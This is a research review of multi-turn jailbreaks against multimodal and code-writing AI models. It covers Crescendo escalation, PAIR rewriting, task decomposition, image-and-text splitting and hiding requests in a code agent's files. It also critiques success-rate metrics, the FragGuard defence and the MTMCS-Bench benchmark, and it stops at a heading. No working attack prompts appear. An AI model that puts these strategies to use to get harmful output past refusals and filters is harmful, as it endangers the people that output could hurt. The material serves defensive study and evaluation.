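# Multi-turn jailbreaks of multimodal models and of models that write and run code

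## What a multi-turn jailbreak is, and what images and code change

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, meant to make an AI model produce something that its safety training should lead it to refuse. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker spreads the attempt over several messages. Researchers first studied these attacks in text chat with large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Many such models now also accept images, and many write and run code, which gives attackers more ways to attempt a jailbreak.

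### Why a model refuses

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, in which it learns to predict text largely taken from the internet. Some of that text is dangerous, and at this stage the model has no particular tendency to withhold it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the usual next steps. Developers tune the model on a small set of good answers written by people. Then people compare outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developers adjust the main model until its outputs score well on that prediction. If the people comparing outputs prefer a refusal to a recipe for nerve gas, the model becomes more likely to refuse such requests.

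This procedure does not remove the recipe from the model. In *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) distinguish refusal training from keeping harmful knowledge out of the model. Developers can try to keep it out by filtering the pre-training data, but this makes the model less useful when the harmful skill also has legitimate uses. For example, people pay for a model that codes well, but the same skill can be used in a cyberattack.

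Refusal is a learned tendency, and it is most reliable in situations that resemble the training. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* that developers often train models to refuse using single-turn conversations (a turn is one user message and the model's reply). A ten-turn attack is then some way outside what the training covered. Developers try to close such gaps with adversarial training, which means inventing attacks and training the model to refuse them. They also add guardrails, which are separate filters that check the model's inputs or outputs.

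In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, so NIST classifies it under "direct prompting." NIST separates this from indirect prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will process for someone else.

### Escalating, rewriting, splitting

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing multi-turn attacks, use a piece of notation that makes the main designs easy to tell apart. The reply at turn *t* is

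*r*ₜ = *M*(*q*ₜ | *H*ₜ₋₁)

where *M* is the target model (the one whose safety is under test), *q*ₜ is the attacker's new message and *H*ₜ₋₁ is the conversation up to that point. The designs differ mostly in what *H* contains.

Crescendo relies on the conversation history, *H*. Mark Russinovich, Ahmed Salem and Ronen Eldan introduced the method in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024). The conversation opens with a harmless question near the real topic, and each later message asks for slightly more, building on what the model has just written. Russinovich and his colleagues compare this to a salesman getting a foot in the door. Microsoft reported in April 2024 that the method usually needs fewer than ten turns, and that its standard prompt filter missed the attack because no single message was a threat. Crescendo became significantly less effective when Microsoft gave the same filter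 the whole conversation, without otherwise improving it.

PAIR works with an empty *H*. Patrick Chao, Alexander Robey and colleagues described it in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023). One language model, the attacker, writes a prompt, the target answers, and the attacker rewrites the prompt based on the answer and tries again. The target receives every version as the first message of a new conversation, so only the attacker retains the earlier attempts. The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which reprints the work, reports that PAIR is more than 250 times as efficient as an earlier method that needed hundreds of thousands of queries.

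Decomposition splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) study a version with two models in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. The attacker has a weak model without safeguards and access to a strong model that refuses harmful requests. The weak model will attempt anything but lacks the knowledge to do the harmful task alone. The strong model answers the harmless-looking parts in separate queries, and the weak model combines the answers.

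Crescendo and decomposition both use messages that look harmless individually, but a successful Crescendo conversation ends with the target itself producing the harmful content, while under decomposition the target may never produce anything objectionable. A judge (the model, program or person that decides whether an attack worked) could then read every reply and find nothing wrong. Microsoft's remedy of filtering the whole conversation doesn't help if the pieces are spread across different conversations. Brown and colleagues propose defences that track a user's queries across sessions.

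The literature does not use these names consistently, and PAIR is classified least consistently of all. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of multi-turn interaction, discusses PAIR under multi-turn jailbreaks, while Li and colleagues list it among their single-turn attacks. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, a platform for testing multimodal models, note that PAIR builds up no conversational context and Crescendo does. Their distinction is more useful, since PAIR makes many attempts of one turn each.

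### What the success rate counts

Nearly every result in this field is an attack success rate:

attack success rate = (test cases in which the judge decides the attack worked ÷ all valid test cases) × 100%

A test case is normally one harmful request from a fixed list. If attackers succeed on 169 of 240 requests, the attack success rate is 70.4%. That rate depends on how the study defines success and on a judge that can make mistakes. Wang and colleagues separate full success, where the model provides the harmful capability, from partial success, where the answer is incomplete but still usable. With *F* full successes, *P* partial successes and *N* valid cases, a study can report *F*/*N* or (*F* + *P*)/*N*. In their Crescendo runs, the two rates differed by tens of percentage points.

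The formula also leaves out effort. A request usually counts as broken if any attempt on it succeeds, so the success rate rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which is about 40% for *p* = 5% and *k* = 10. Independence is a simplification, since real attackers learn from their failures, but the number of attempts matters in practice too. When Zhang and colleagues gave five attacks the same budget of turns and retries, some lost much of their advantage. They conclude that the success rate partly measures how much searching the attacker was allowed to do.

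### The text-only starting point

By mid-2024, several defences had cut the success rate of automated attacks to near zero on standard tests. Li and colleagues had experienced red teamers, people whose job is to attack models to find their weaknesses, attack four of these defences. The red teamers used an ordinary multi-turn chat and worked through 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. Each had at most 30 minutes per request, and up to three people could try the same one. Human reviewers and then a language model had to confirm each success. For comparison, the researchers ran six automated single-turn attacks against the three defences whose code was public.

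| Defence | Humans, multi-turn | Best single automated attack | Six automated attacks pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RR (alters the model's internal representations) | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT (adversarial training on internal activations) | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA (a modified form of refusal training) | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET (closed-source) | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

"Pooled" means a request counts as broken if any automated attack broke it. The automated figures for CYGNET come from that defence's own paper, and Li and colleagues warn against comparing them directly with the human figure.

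The figures people usually cite from this study, a success rate of over 70% for humans and single digits for automated attacks, apply to only two of the four defenses, LAT and CYGNET. Humans succeeded about half the time against RR, and DERTA was already weak against automated attacks. Humans did better than automated attacks against all four defenses, and the gap was very large for three of them.

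It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from having several turns. The attackers who had more turns were also human, with half an hour each and a choice of sampling temperatures (how random the model's replies are), while the programs ran under fixed computing budgets. Some of the programs had the advantage of access to the model's internals. Of the successful human attacks on HarmBench requests, 91.6% took more than one turn, which suggests that the extra turns helped, but nobody checked how many would have worked in one. Li and colleagues propose restricting red teamers to a single turn as a follow-up. They describe the results as evidence that the defences are vulnerable, and decline to treat them as a one-to-one comparison between people and programs.

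*MultiBreak* (2026), a large text-only test set, removes humans from the comparison. For the same harmful requests, its multi-turn conversations succeeded more often than single-turn prompts from an automated generator, and the success rate rose with the number of turns. This is better evidence that turns matter, but *MultiBreak* groups conversations by how many turns a successful jailbreak had needed, so the long conversations were in the set because they had worked.

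Some models have since become much firmer in refusing direct requests, and attackers have changed methods. Brown and colleagues wrote fifty multiple-choice biosecurity questions that strong, safety-trained models refuse and weak models get wrong, then allowed each attack twelve calls to the strong model per question. OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, answered 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly. PAIR raised that to 13.3% and Crescendo to 13.0%. Decomposition raised it to 45.3%, or 50.6% after the team trained the weak model to write better sub-questions.

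Those scores come from a multiple-choice test, so any method that produces an answer gets some questions right by chance. A refusal scores zero, which puts GPT-5's 1.3% below what blind guessing would get. Brown and colleagues therefore define the attacker's real gain as the score with the strong model's help minus the weak model's score alone, which is close to guessing. The advantage of decomposition also depends on the target, because splitting up a task helps when the model would otherwise refuse. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 64.7% of the questions correctly with no attack, and PAIR (88.0%) beat the basic decomposition attack (79.3%) on that model.

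The time needed to jailbreak a model is similarly uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's attacks on leading models, reports that one model took about 10 minutes to break and another, released six months later, took over seven hours. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes this as a 40-fold difference in expert effort. The team had still broken every model it tried. Within a single model, biological misuse took around five hours and other harmful topics around ten minutes, because companies had concentrated their defences on biology. A success rate from biosecurity questions is therefore a poor guide to how the same model will respond to requests for malware.

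### Turns and agent steps

A chat model replies to a message and waits for the next one. NIST defines an agent as a program that can interact with its environment and take self-directed actions towards a goal that someone else has set. A code agent is a language model with tools for reading, writing and running code. Software connected to the model runs the command it writes and returns the result as new input, and the cycle repeats. An agent step is one action that the agent takes by itself between two user messages, such as editing a file or running a command.

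One user message can set off forty agent steps, but this is still one turn because the attacker sent only one message. A Crescendo conversation of eight turns may contain no agent steps, yet the attacker sends eight messages and can adapt seven of them to the target's earlier replies. Studies of agents often use "turn", "step" and "multi-step" loosely, and a reader who mistakes a forty-step task for a forty-turn attack will wrongly conclude that the study tested a persistent attacker. More turns give the attacker more opportunities to adapt, while more steps give the model more opportunities to detect a problem and stop, but also more time to do damage if it doesn't.

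### What images add

A multimodal model accepts images, and sometimes audio or video, along with text. An attacker can use an image in two different ways. The first is to carry words, as a photograph of a page does. Wang and colleagues test this with a platform that turns the attacker's text into a picture, a sound recording or a video without changing the request. They measure whether refusal training that developers did mostly in text still works when the request arrives in one of these forms.

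The other possibility, which has no counterpart in text chat, is that a harmless picture and a harmless sentence can together make a harmful request, because the sentence refers to what the picture shows. A guardrail that checks only the text, or that checks the text and image separately, will pass the request. Several turns make this harder to catch, because the image stays in *H* and a message can refer to a picture from much earlier in the conversation. Whoever judges the exchange needs the picture, the message and everything between them.

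### What code adds

A jailbroken chat model produces text that a person still has to read and act on, but code can act directly. NIST points out that applications may turn a model's output into a command and execute it without human supervision, and an agent does this many times in one task. An action the agent takes during the task can then cause harm, even when its final message to the user is innocuous.

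The input also changes with a code agent, which usually starts work in a folder of existing files that go into the model's context along with the user's message. NIST traces many weaknesses of these systems to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel. An attacker who controls the folder can therefore put part of a request in the files and the rest in the chat, and a test that checks only the chat will miss the part in the files.

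Code also makes intent hard to judge. Most pieces of a malicious program are ordinary programming, which a useful model has to be willing to write. Decomposition did best in the biosecurity tests under this same condition. Refusing more requests would stop some of these attacks but would also increase over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

Do the attacks that researchers developed in text still succeed when the conversation includes images, or when the model writes and runs code? And do the tests, most of which began as ways to grade chat replies, still measure what they are meant to in those settings?

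## Experiments in which an adaptive attacker uses images

An adaptive attacker is a person or model that chooses each new message based on the target's last reply. Giving such an attacker images has so far made less difference than the choice of attacking model or the number of attempts. Most of the evidence comes from Wang and colleagues at Duke University, who ran about 11,700 tests on six multimodal models. Smaller studies of attacks designed around images report higher success rates, but it is often unclear how much the images contributed.

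### Six models, three strategies, ten turns

Wang and colleagues took 200 harmful goals from two public lists, AdvBench and JailbreakBench. The targets were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-4o, two of Google's Gemini Flash models and two of Alibaba's Qwen Omni models. GPT-4o was also the attacker, and GPT-5.2 judged the replies. Each attack could last up to ten turns, ending early if it fully succeeded but continuing after a partial success.

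The team compared three strategies. Crescendo escalates gradually within one conversation. PAIR repeatedly rewrites a prompt and tries each version in a new conversation. Violent Durian also stays in one conversation, but it puts the target under heavy pressure from the first message. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of goals with a full success, followed by the percentage with a full or partial success. All of these runs used text only.

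| Target | Direct request | Crescendo | PAIR | Violent Durian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.0 / 4.0 | 13 / 49 | 46 / 69 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-4o | 3.0 / 3.5 | 28 / 73 | 83 / 99 | 27 / 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.5 / 8.5 | 50 / 84 | 93 / 98 | 31 / 45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.5 / 6.5 | 27 / 83 | 67 / 95 | 9 / 22 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.5 / 1.0 | 20 / 67 | 79 / 99 | 72 / 80 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 2.0 / 3.0 | 34 / 79 | 82 / 98 | 25 / 28 |
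| All six | 3.1 / 4.4 | 28.5 / 72.6 | 74.8 / 92.9 | 27.5 / 36.2 |

PAIR, the only one of the three attacks that doesn't build up a conversation, did best by a wide margin. Ten fresh starts worked better here than one ten-turn conversation. A plausible reason is that a refusal does not carry over into PAIR's next attempt, although Crescendo can also withdraw a refused message, up to three times per run.

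Crescendo's result depends on what counts as success. It got at least a partial success on 72.6% of goals, nearly as many as PAIR on some targets, but a full success on only 28.5%. This may be partly because the judge was given the goal and the current reply without the earlier turns, so it could not count harm that builds up over several replies. That disadvantages Crescendo more than PAIR, whose replies stand alone. The turn limit may also have reduced Crescendo's success rate, since its successes were still accumulating at turn ten. Violent Durian had 39% of its successes in the first three turns, compared with the 30% expected if they were spread evenly.

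Some of the jump from 3.1% comes from trying more often. Each direct request was sent once, while PAIR could send ten prompts. If repeated direct requests succeeded independently at 3.1% each, ten attempts would achieve about 27% of the goals, which is close to Crescendo's figure. The true number is surely lower, because a model that has refused a request will usually refuse the same words again. Still, the table doesn't separate the effect of strategy from that of extra attempts, at least for Crescendo and Violent Durian, but PAIR's 74.8% is too high for repetition alone to explain.

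A model's response to direct requests is a poor predictor of how well it will resist attack. Qwen2.5-Omni had the lowest success rate of any model for direct requests (0.5%) but by far the highest for Violent Durian (72%). Violent Durian never fully succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6, yet PAIR broke it on 46% of the goals. A tester who tried only direct requests on Qwen2.5-Omni, or only Violent Durian on Claude Sonnet 4.6, would have thought the model secure. The ranking of the strategies varied less between the two lists of goals than between models. PAIR was well ahead on both lists, with full success rates of 70% on AdvBench and 80% on JailbreakBench.

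### Switching the form of delivery

In the part of their experiment that involves images, Wang and colleagues tested only whether an attacker gains by changing the form of its messages from turn to turn. They ran Crescendo and Violent Durian again on all 200 goals, and before each turn the platform converted the attacker's text into the next form on a list. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o accept only text and images, so their runs used those two. The Gemini and Qwen models also received audio and video. PAIR has no switching version, because each of its prompts opens a new conversation.

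The goals, strategy, attacking model and turn budget all stayed the same, so a consistent difference should come from the form of delivery. With switching, average full success fell from 28.5% to 24.0% for Crescendo and from 27.5% to 24.1% for Violent Durian.

Two strategies, six targets and two definitions of success gave 24 comparisons. For each, the team calculated a 95% confidence interval, the range of differences that the data reasonably allow. In 18 comparisons the interval included zero, so there may have been no effect. In the other six, the whole interval favoured staying with text over switching.

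About one of 24 comparisons would be expected to look significant by chance, so the researchers also applied a correction for multiple testing. The only full-success result that remained significant was against GPT-4o, where switching lowered Violent Durian's full success by 11.9 percentage points, with an interval from 4.6 to 19.1. Six intervals were on the same side of zero, more than chance would normally produce, so switching may slightly reduce success. However, the six results are not independent, because the two definitions of success use the same runs.

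GPT-4o may be a special case. It refused only 71% of direct requests sent as images, the lowest refusal rate in the study, but none of its other replies was a full success. That figure doesn't count unusable replies as refusals, and the team links persistently empty replies to content filters run by the model's provider. If such a filter blanks some replies to images, an attack that switches to images loses turns, which would explain the drop, though the experiment doesn't test this.

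The six models refused between 90% and 99% of direct requests in every form of delivery, except for GPT-4o with images. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 93% of requests in text and 96% in images, while Qwen2.5-Omni refused 99% in text and 96% in images.

### Why the successful runs looked faster

Among the Crescendo runs that succeeded, however, those with switching needed fewer turns on all six targets. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, they averaged 4.5 turns with switching and 5.8 without. This does not necessarily mean that switching wears down a model's defences more quickly.

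This average leaves out every run that failed, so an attack can look faster just because its slow successes have become failures. Suppose that a plain-text attack succeeds on five goals out of ten, at turns 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, for an average of 6. If switching makes no difference to the first three and causes the last two to fail, the average drops to 4, although no goal was reached any sooner.

Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with all the runs. They calculated the share of all goals the attack had broken by each turn and compared the areas under these curves. The area is larger if an attack breaks more goals or breaks them earlier. Ten of twelve comparisons showed no reliable difference, and the other two favoured text. They also used a method from medical survival studies that counts failed runs as attacks that had not succeeded by turn ten. With this method, they found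 no significant difference in timing after correction. So switching changed the course of some successful attacks but did not make success more likely or quicker overall.

The test's main limitation is that its pictures had no meaning beyond the words on them. It shows that these models recognise a harmful message about equally well in several forms, but it doesn't cover what happens when a picture supplies something the words leave out.

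### A different attacker

Changing the model that wrote the messages had a much larger effect than changing their form. On a subset of 50 goals, Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, and kept everything else the same. The average rate of full success rose from 25% to 69% for Crescendo, from 69% to 83% for PAIR and from 25% to 40% for Violent Durian. The size of the change varied between targets, and four of the six Crescendo comparisons remained statistically significant after correction.

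That is a 44-point gain for Crescendo, compared with a loss of 4.5 points from switching on the full set of goals. PAIR's lead over Crescendo on these goals also fell from 44 points with GPT-4o attacking to 14 with DeepSeek-V3. Much of PAIR's advantage in the main table may therefore come from GPT-4o being poor at running a Crescendo conversation. GPT-4o never refused outright to take part, so refusals by the attacker don't explain its weaker results. It may have written milder messages or planned less well.

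This is probably the study's most important result for anyone using these figures to decide whether a model is safe, because the apparent vulnerability of the same targets to Crescendo nearly tripled between the two sets of runs. The switching test used only GPT-4o as the attacker, so it also leaves open how images would affect a stronger attacker's results. Such an attacker might benefit more from images, or it might do so well with text alone that images add nothing.

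### Pictures that mean something

Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Adaptive Prompting Attack on Large Vision-Language Models*, gave an adaptive attacker pictures with content of their own. They found that simply adding pictures to an existing multi-turn text attack can backfire, because an obviously harmful picture makes the target more cautious. Their attack, MAPA, therefore tries each turn's message with and without a picture, continues from the most promising reply, and can go back a turn if the conversation isn't making progress.

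The main targets were three fairly small open models: LLaVA-1.6 (7 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion) and Llama 3.2 Vision (11 billion). On 60 requests from HarmBench, MAPA succeeded 96.6% of the time on average. Chain of Attack, a multi-turn method designed for text, came second with 85.0%. Two other multi-turn text methods, FootInTheDoor and ActorAttack, reached 70.0% and 61.7%, and two single-turn attacks that use images reached 45.6% and 28.5%. On JailbreakBench, MAPA scored 88.9%, Chain of Attack scored 67.8%, and both single-turn image attacks scored zero.

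Every multi-turn text attack in these comparisons beat both single-turn image attacks, which suggests that interaction matters more than images. The attacks also differ in many other ways, so the comparisons don't prove it.

MAPA tries several versions of each message, so its higher success rate could come from sending more queries. Choi and colleagues checked this by running the competing multi-turn methods repeatedly until they had used about as many queries. MAPA still succeeded more often. On Llama 3.2 Vision, it averaged 34.3 queries per request, almost exactly as many as Chain of Attack, and succeeded on 91.7% of requests, compared with 85.0% for Chain of Attack. The competitors' success rates are identical to those in the main comparison, which suggests that the main comparison already used this query budget.

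The team also attacked GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model. MAPA succeeded 88.3% of the time and Chain of Attack 53.3%. When GPT-4o-mini replaced a specialised open model as the judge, the figures rose to 93.3% and 73.3%, so changing only the judge cut MAPA's lead from 35 percentage points to 20.

### Taking the picture away

Choi and colleagues ran restricted versions of MAPA on 30 HarmBench requests to isolate the effect of the picture. One version used text only, and another always added a picture to the same text. A third also reworded the text so that the picture carried part of the meaning. Each version made one attempt per request, over several turns.

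| Version | LLaVA | Qwen | Llama | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free choice at each turn | 83.3% | 86.7% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Text only | 76.7% | 73.3% | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| Same text, always with a picture | 73.3% | 70.0% | 43.3% | 62.2% |
| Reworded text, always with a picture | 60.0% | 63.3% | 20.0% | 47.8% |

Adding a picture to every message made the attack less successful than using text alone. On LLaVA and Qwen it succeeded on only one fewer request out of 30, which means very little, but on Llama it succeeded on seven fewer. Choi and colleagues attribute the drop on Llama to its stronger defences against images, since it seemed to recognise harmful content in a picture and become more resistant. The attack did worst when it moved part of the meaning into the picture, which they suggest made the original request less clear.

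Attackers split a request between picture and words to hide it from text filters. In this experiment, splitting the request lowered the attacker's success rate from 72.2% to 47.8%. The targets had no separate text filter, however, so hiding the request gained the attacker little. The trade-off could be different against a system with such a filter.

The version with a free choice beat the text-only version by 7.8 points, or seven more successes out of 90. This is the study's best evidence that images help an attacker who knows when to use them. But the free-choice version also got three tries at each turn, while the text-only version got one. Some of the gain could come from having more replies to choose from, so a fairer test would give both versions three tries. For comparison, letting MAPA attempt each request up to three times, with lessons from its failures, raised its success rate by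 8.9 points.

In successful attacks on the full set of requests, most messages sent to LLaVA and Qwen included pictures, and Choi and colleagues conclude that pictures work better than text alone. The restricted runs don't support this, since text-only attacks did slightly better on both models. Two of the three available message types included a picture, so an attacker who chose at random would have used pictures about two-thirds of the time.

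Two defences reduced MAPA's success rate, but it still succeeded on 68.9% of requests against AdaShield, which adds a protective instruction to the prompt, and on 75.0% against Llama Guard 3 Vision, a guardrail that can inspect images. The reported drops of 20 and 13.9 points are relative to the 88.9% success rate on the 30-request subset. Relative to the 96.6% on the full set, the drops are about 28 and 22 points.

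All the restricted versions used several turns, so these runs don't measure what the extra turns contribute. *VRSA* (2025) tested this in a small experiment. Its attack uses a series of related pictures that the model has to interpret together. The attack succeeded 66% of the time whether the pictures arrived one per turn or all in a single message. However, the conversation followed a set pattern, so the attack didn't adapt to the model's replies, which is the main advantage of using several turns.

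*VRSA* also tested the pictures separately from the written explanations that went with them. In a single message, the pictures alone succeeded 52% of the time and the explanations alone 12%.

Researchers have since begun to train the attacker. *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (Cui, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attacker trained on GPT-4o succeeded on roughly 80% of test requests against GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and ByteDance's Seed 2.0.

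### A fixed conversation about one image

Das, Jawad and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attack in Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, present an attack and a defence, together called MJAD-MLLMs. The attack is not adaptive, because its three messages about a single image follow the same pattern for every request. The attacker starts with a harmless message and asks for more in the next two. The images come from MM-SafetyBench, a public test set with 13 categories, and combine a picture with printed words.

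Two language models scored each reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the attack counted as successful if either gave a score of at least 4. By the third turn, the attack had succeeded on 91.5% of requests to LLaVA-7B, 82.3% to Gemini 2.0 Flash and 77.3% to GPT-4o. The success rate was higher at turn three than at turn two for all five targets, which Das and colleagues take as evidence that longer conversations weaken a model's safeguards.

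A simpler explanation is that the third message asks for the harmful content more directly than the second, so a model that complies will produce more of it at that point, whether or not the earlier messages made it more likely to comply. Sending the third message alone in a new conversation would help separate the two explanations.

The pattern also depends on the judges. When Das and colleagues replaced one of the two scoring models, the success rate against LLaVA-13B fell from 24.4% at turn two to 16.5% at turn three. The replacement lowered the third-turn rate from 77.3% to 67.5% for GPT-4o and from 82.3% to 68.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The results for LLaVA-7B hardly changed.

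Against GPT-4o, the three-message attack scored 77.3%, about nine points above the best of three earlier single-turn image attacks (68.6%). But replacing one judge changed the new attack's score by ten points, and the older attack's score is copied from its own paper. On LLaVA-7B, the lead was 19 points (91.5% to 72.1%), which is larger than any judge effect seen on that model, though the older score is again copied from the original paper. Every conversation included the image, so the experiments did not test whether the same three steps would work in text alone.

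### Checking the reply in pieces

The defence, FragGuard, ignores the image and the user's messages and checks only what the target is about to say. It cuts the reply into short fragments, and three language models score each fragment for harmfulness. If *T*ⱼₖ is the score that model *j* gives to fragment *k*, the score for the whole reply is

*T* = max *T*ⱼₖ, taken over all three models and all fragments.

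If *T* is above a set threshold, the user gets a standard refusal instead of the reply. The idea is that a harmful passage may go unnoticed in a long, mostly harmless answer but will stand out when a model reads it separately.

FragGuard cut the attack success rate at the third turn from 91.5% to 1.0% on LLaVA-7B and from 77.3% to 8.1% on GPT-4o. Most of this reduction comes from having three models read the reply, since success fell to 4.4% and 13.5% when they scored the reply as a whole. Splitting the reply into fragments lowered the rate by another three to five percentage points.

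This rule could block many harmless answers, especially long ones, because one high score from one model on one fragment is enough to block an answer. If each score had a 1% chance of being wrongly high, and the scores were independent, FragGuard would block a harmless answer of ten fragments, which gets 30 scores, about 26% of the time. The real rate could be much lower. Das and colleagues conclude that the defence leaves ordinary use unharmed, but they tested harmless use with only one image and one question, so the rate of over-refusal is essentially unknown.

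A second evaluation is also partly circular, because the small model Mistral 7B was both one of the three models that filtered replies and one of the two that judged whether the attack succeeded. The filter was likely to block any reply that Mistral found harmful before Mistral graded it. The near-zero success rates, such as 0.0% for GPT-4o, are therefore weaker evidence than they look.

The attacker couldn't respond to the filter either. Its messages followed a set pattern, so a blocked reply counted as a failure. MAPA, which can retry and change direction, still succeeded on 75% of requests when its targets had a guardrail. That guardrail is different from FragGuard, and FragGuard with three models may well be stronger, but it still needs to be tested against an attacker that learns from being blocked.

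### Agreement and conflict

The two studies that compared an attack with and without images, while keeping the strategy the same, both found that images lowered its success. Success fell slightly when Wang and colleagues moved some of the messages out of text, and by ten points when Choi and colleagues, in their restricted runs, added a picture to every message. One study used pictures of text, the other used pictures with content, and they had no attacker or target in common, so it would be surprising if both had missed a large general advantage for images.

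The pictures in *VRSA* were far more effective than its text, but that text was written to accompany pictures and was never meant to work alone. Choi and colleagues' text-only version was a complete attack, so the two results need not conflict. An attack built around a picture can depend on that picture and still be no more effective than a good text attack.

The results conflict on whether extra turns help. Das and colleagues found that success rose as the conversation went on, *VRSA* found no benefit from extra turns, and the strongest attack in Wang and colleagues' main experiment started a new conversation every time. Some of the conflict arises because the papers use "turn" for different things. PAIR can learn from the target over ten attempts, though each starts a new conversation, while the *VRSA* attack has several turns in one conversation but doesn't learn from the replies. An attack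 can succeed without such learning, as the fixed three-message conversation did against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Among attacks that do adapt, Crescendo's success rate rose from 25% to 69% with a new attacking model, which suggests that the attacker's skill matters a great deal.

The two studies' success rates are not comparable, because the studies defined success differently and took their requests from different lists. Against GPT-4o, 28% of Crescendo attacks and 83% of PAIR attacks fully succeeded, meaning that the reply handed over the harmful capability. The fixed three-message conversations succeeded 77% of the time under a looser definition, which accepted a high score from either of two judges. One of the request lists, MM-SafetyBench, includes legal, financial and health advice, where harm is harder to define than in a request for a weapon.

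## Benchmarks of scripted conversations that include images

In a scripted conversation, the designers of a test write all the user's messages in advance. Every model gets the same messages, so differences in the results come from the models, not the attacker. This matters because the results of the experiments with adaptive attackers depended heavily on which model was attacking. A script also lets researchers change one detail of a conversation and keep the rest the same.

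In a scripted conversation, the next message is the same whether the model has refused, complied or misunderstood, while a real attacker would rephrase and try again. A model that resists a script may therefore still be easy to jailbreak. Some benchmarks also script the model's earlier replies, so the tested model writes only the last one. This can make a model look more vulnerable than it is, because a model that would have refused at turn two has to continue a conversation in which it seems to have cooperated.

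### A risk split between picture and words

Suppose a user uploads a photo of a cake topped with walnuts and asks how many people it will serve. In the next message, the user asks for party game ideas and mentions that one guest, Mia, has a nut allergy. Finally, the user asks whether Mia can have the first slice. The walnuts appear only in the photo and the allergy only in the text, so a model will recognize the danger only if it connects the two.

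Now suppose that Mia is allergic to cats instead of nuts. The photo and the last question stay the same, but the right answer is now yes. A model has missed a risk if it says yes both times, and is too cautious if it says no both times. With only the nut allergy version, a tester could not tell a model that understood the situation from one that always says no.

*MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to users who intend harm. Language models wrote its three-message conversations about 752 everyday photos, following two designs. In the escalation design, the conversation starts harmlessly and the third message reveals a harmful aim. The safe version has a different third message. In the context-switch design, the user states the harmful aim at the start and then asks two questions that sound innocent. The safe version changes only the opening message, so the model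 should answer the two questions in the safe version but be wary of them in the harmful one.

The benchmark's advertised 30,080 samples consist of 12,032 user messages and 18,048 quiz questions about what the user wants. Each photo has two designs, each design has a safe and an unsafe version, and each version also has a text-only copy, for a total of 6,016 conversations.

### Missed risks and over-refusal

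Liu and colleagues tested 15 models. GPT-5-mini scored the replies from 1 to 5 for safety in the unsafe conversations and for helpfulness in the safe ones. The table shows seven of the models, with the image and text-only versions combined.

| Model | Escalation: safety | Escalation: helpfulness | Context switch: safety | Context switch: helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.40 | 3.82 | 4.50 | 4.15 |
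| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.32 | 3.45 | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.90 | 3.48 | 4.50 | 3.70 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.45 | 3.55 | 2.85 | 3.65 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 2.25 | 3.53 | 3.57 | 2.78 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.42 | 3.59 | 2.87 | 3.65 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 2.49 | 3.23 | 2.27 | 3.19 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that models trade safety against usefulness. Some of their comparisons fit this conclusion, but others suggest that a model can improve on one measure without getting worse on the other. In the context-switch design, the larger Qwen model was safer than the smaller one but much less helpful, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the second-lowest helpfulness of all 15 models. But GPT-5.2 was the most helpful model in both designs and tied for the highest safety score in one of them. In the escalation design, Claude Opus 4.5 was the safest model and had the median helpfulness.

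The quiz shows more directly whether a model tends to assume good or bad intent. In the escalation design, the small open model LLaVA 1.6 identified the user's aim in 81% of questions about safe conversations but only 25% about unsafe ones, the rate expected from guessing among the four options. It mostly assumed that the user meant well. Claude Opus 4.5 showed the opposite tendency in the context-switch design, identifying the aim in 96% of questions about unsafe conversations and 73% about safe ones.

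Models that were better at recognising a harmful aim did not always reply more safely. When the user stated the aim openly, 14 of the 15 models did better on the quiz questions about unsafe conversations, but six got lower safety scores for their replies. Llama 3.2 90B rose from 50% to 80% on those questions, while its safety score fell from 2.49 to 2.27. The judge used different scoring instructions for the two designs, so small differences in its scores between them mean little.

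The helpfulness score measures over-refusal only roughly, because vague answers and misread photos also lower it. The escalation design may also be too easy a test of over-refusal, since the instructions for writing the safe third message asked for something clearly safe and unrelated to the harmful aim, which few models would refuse. Over-refusal is more likely when an innocent person asks a question that sounds suspicious, as in the context-switch design. Liu and colleagues also cut every reply off at 128 tokens, roughly 100 words, which leaves little room for detail in either helpful or harmful replies.

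Newer models have replaced all seven commercial models in this test, so the rankings are now mostly of historical interest. OpenAI's models improved a lot between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2, so current models may not have the same weaknesses.

### Five defences

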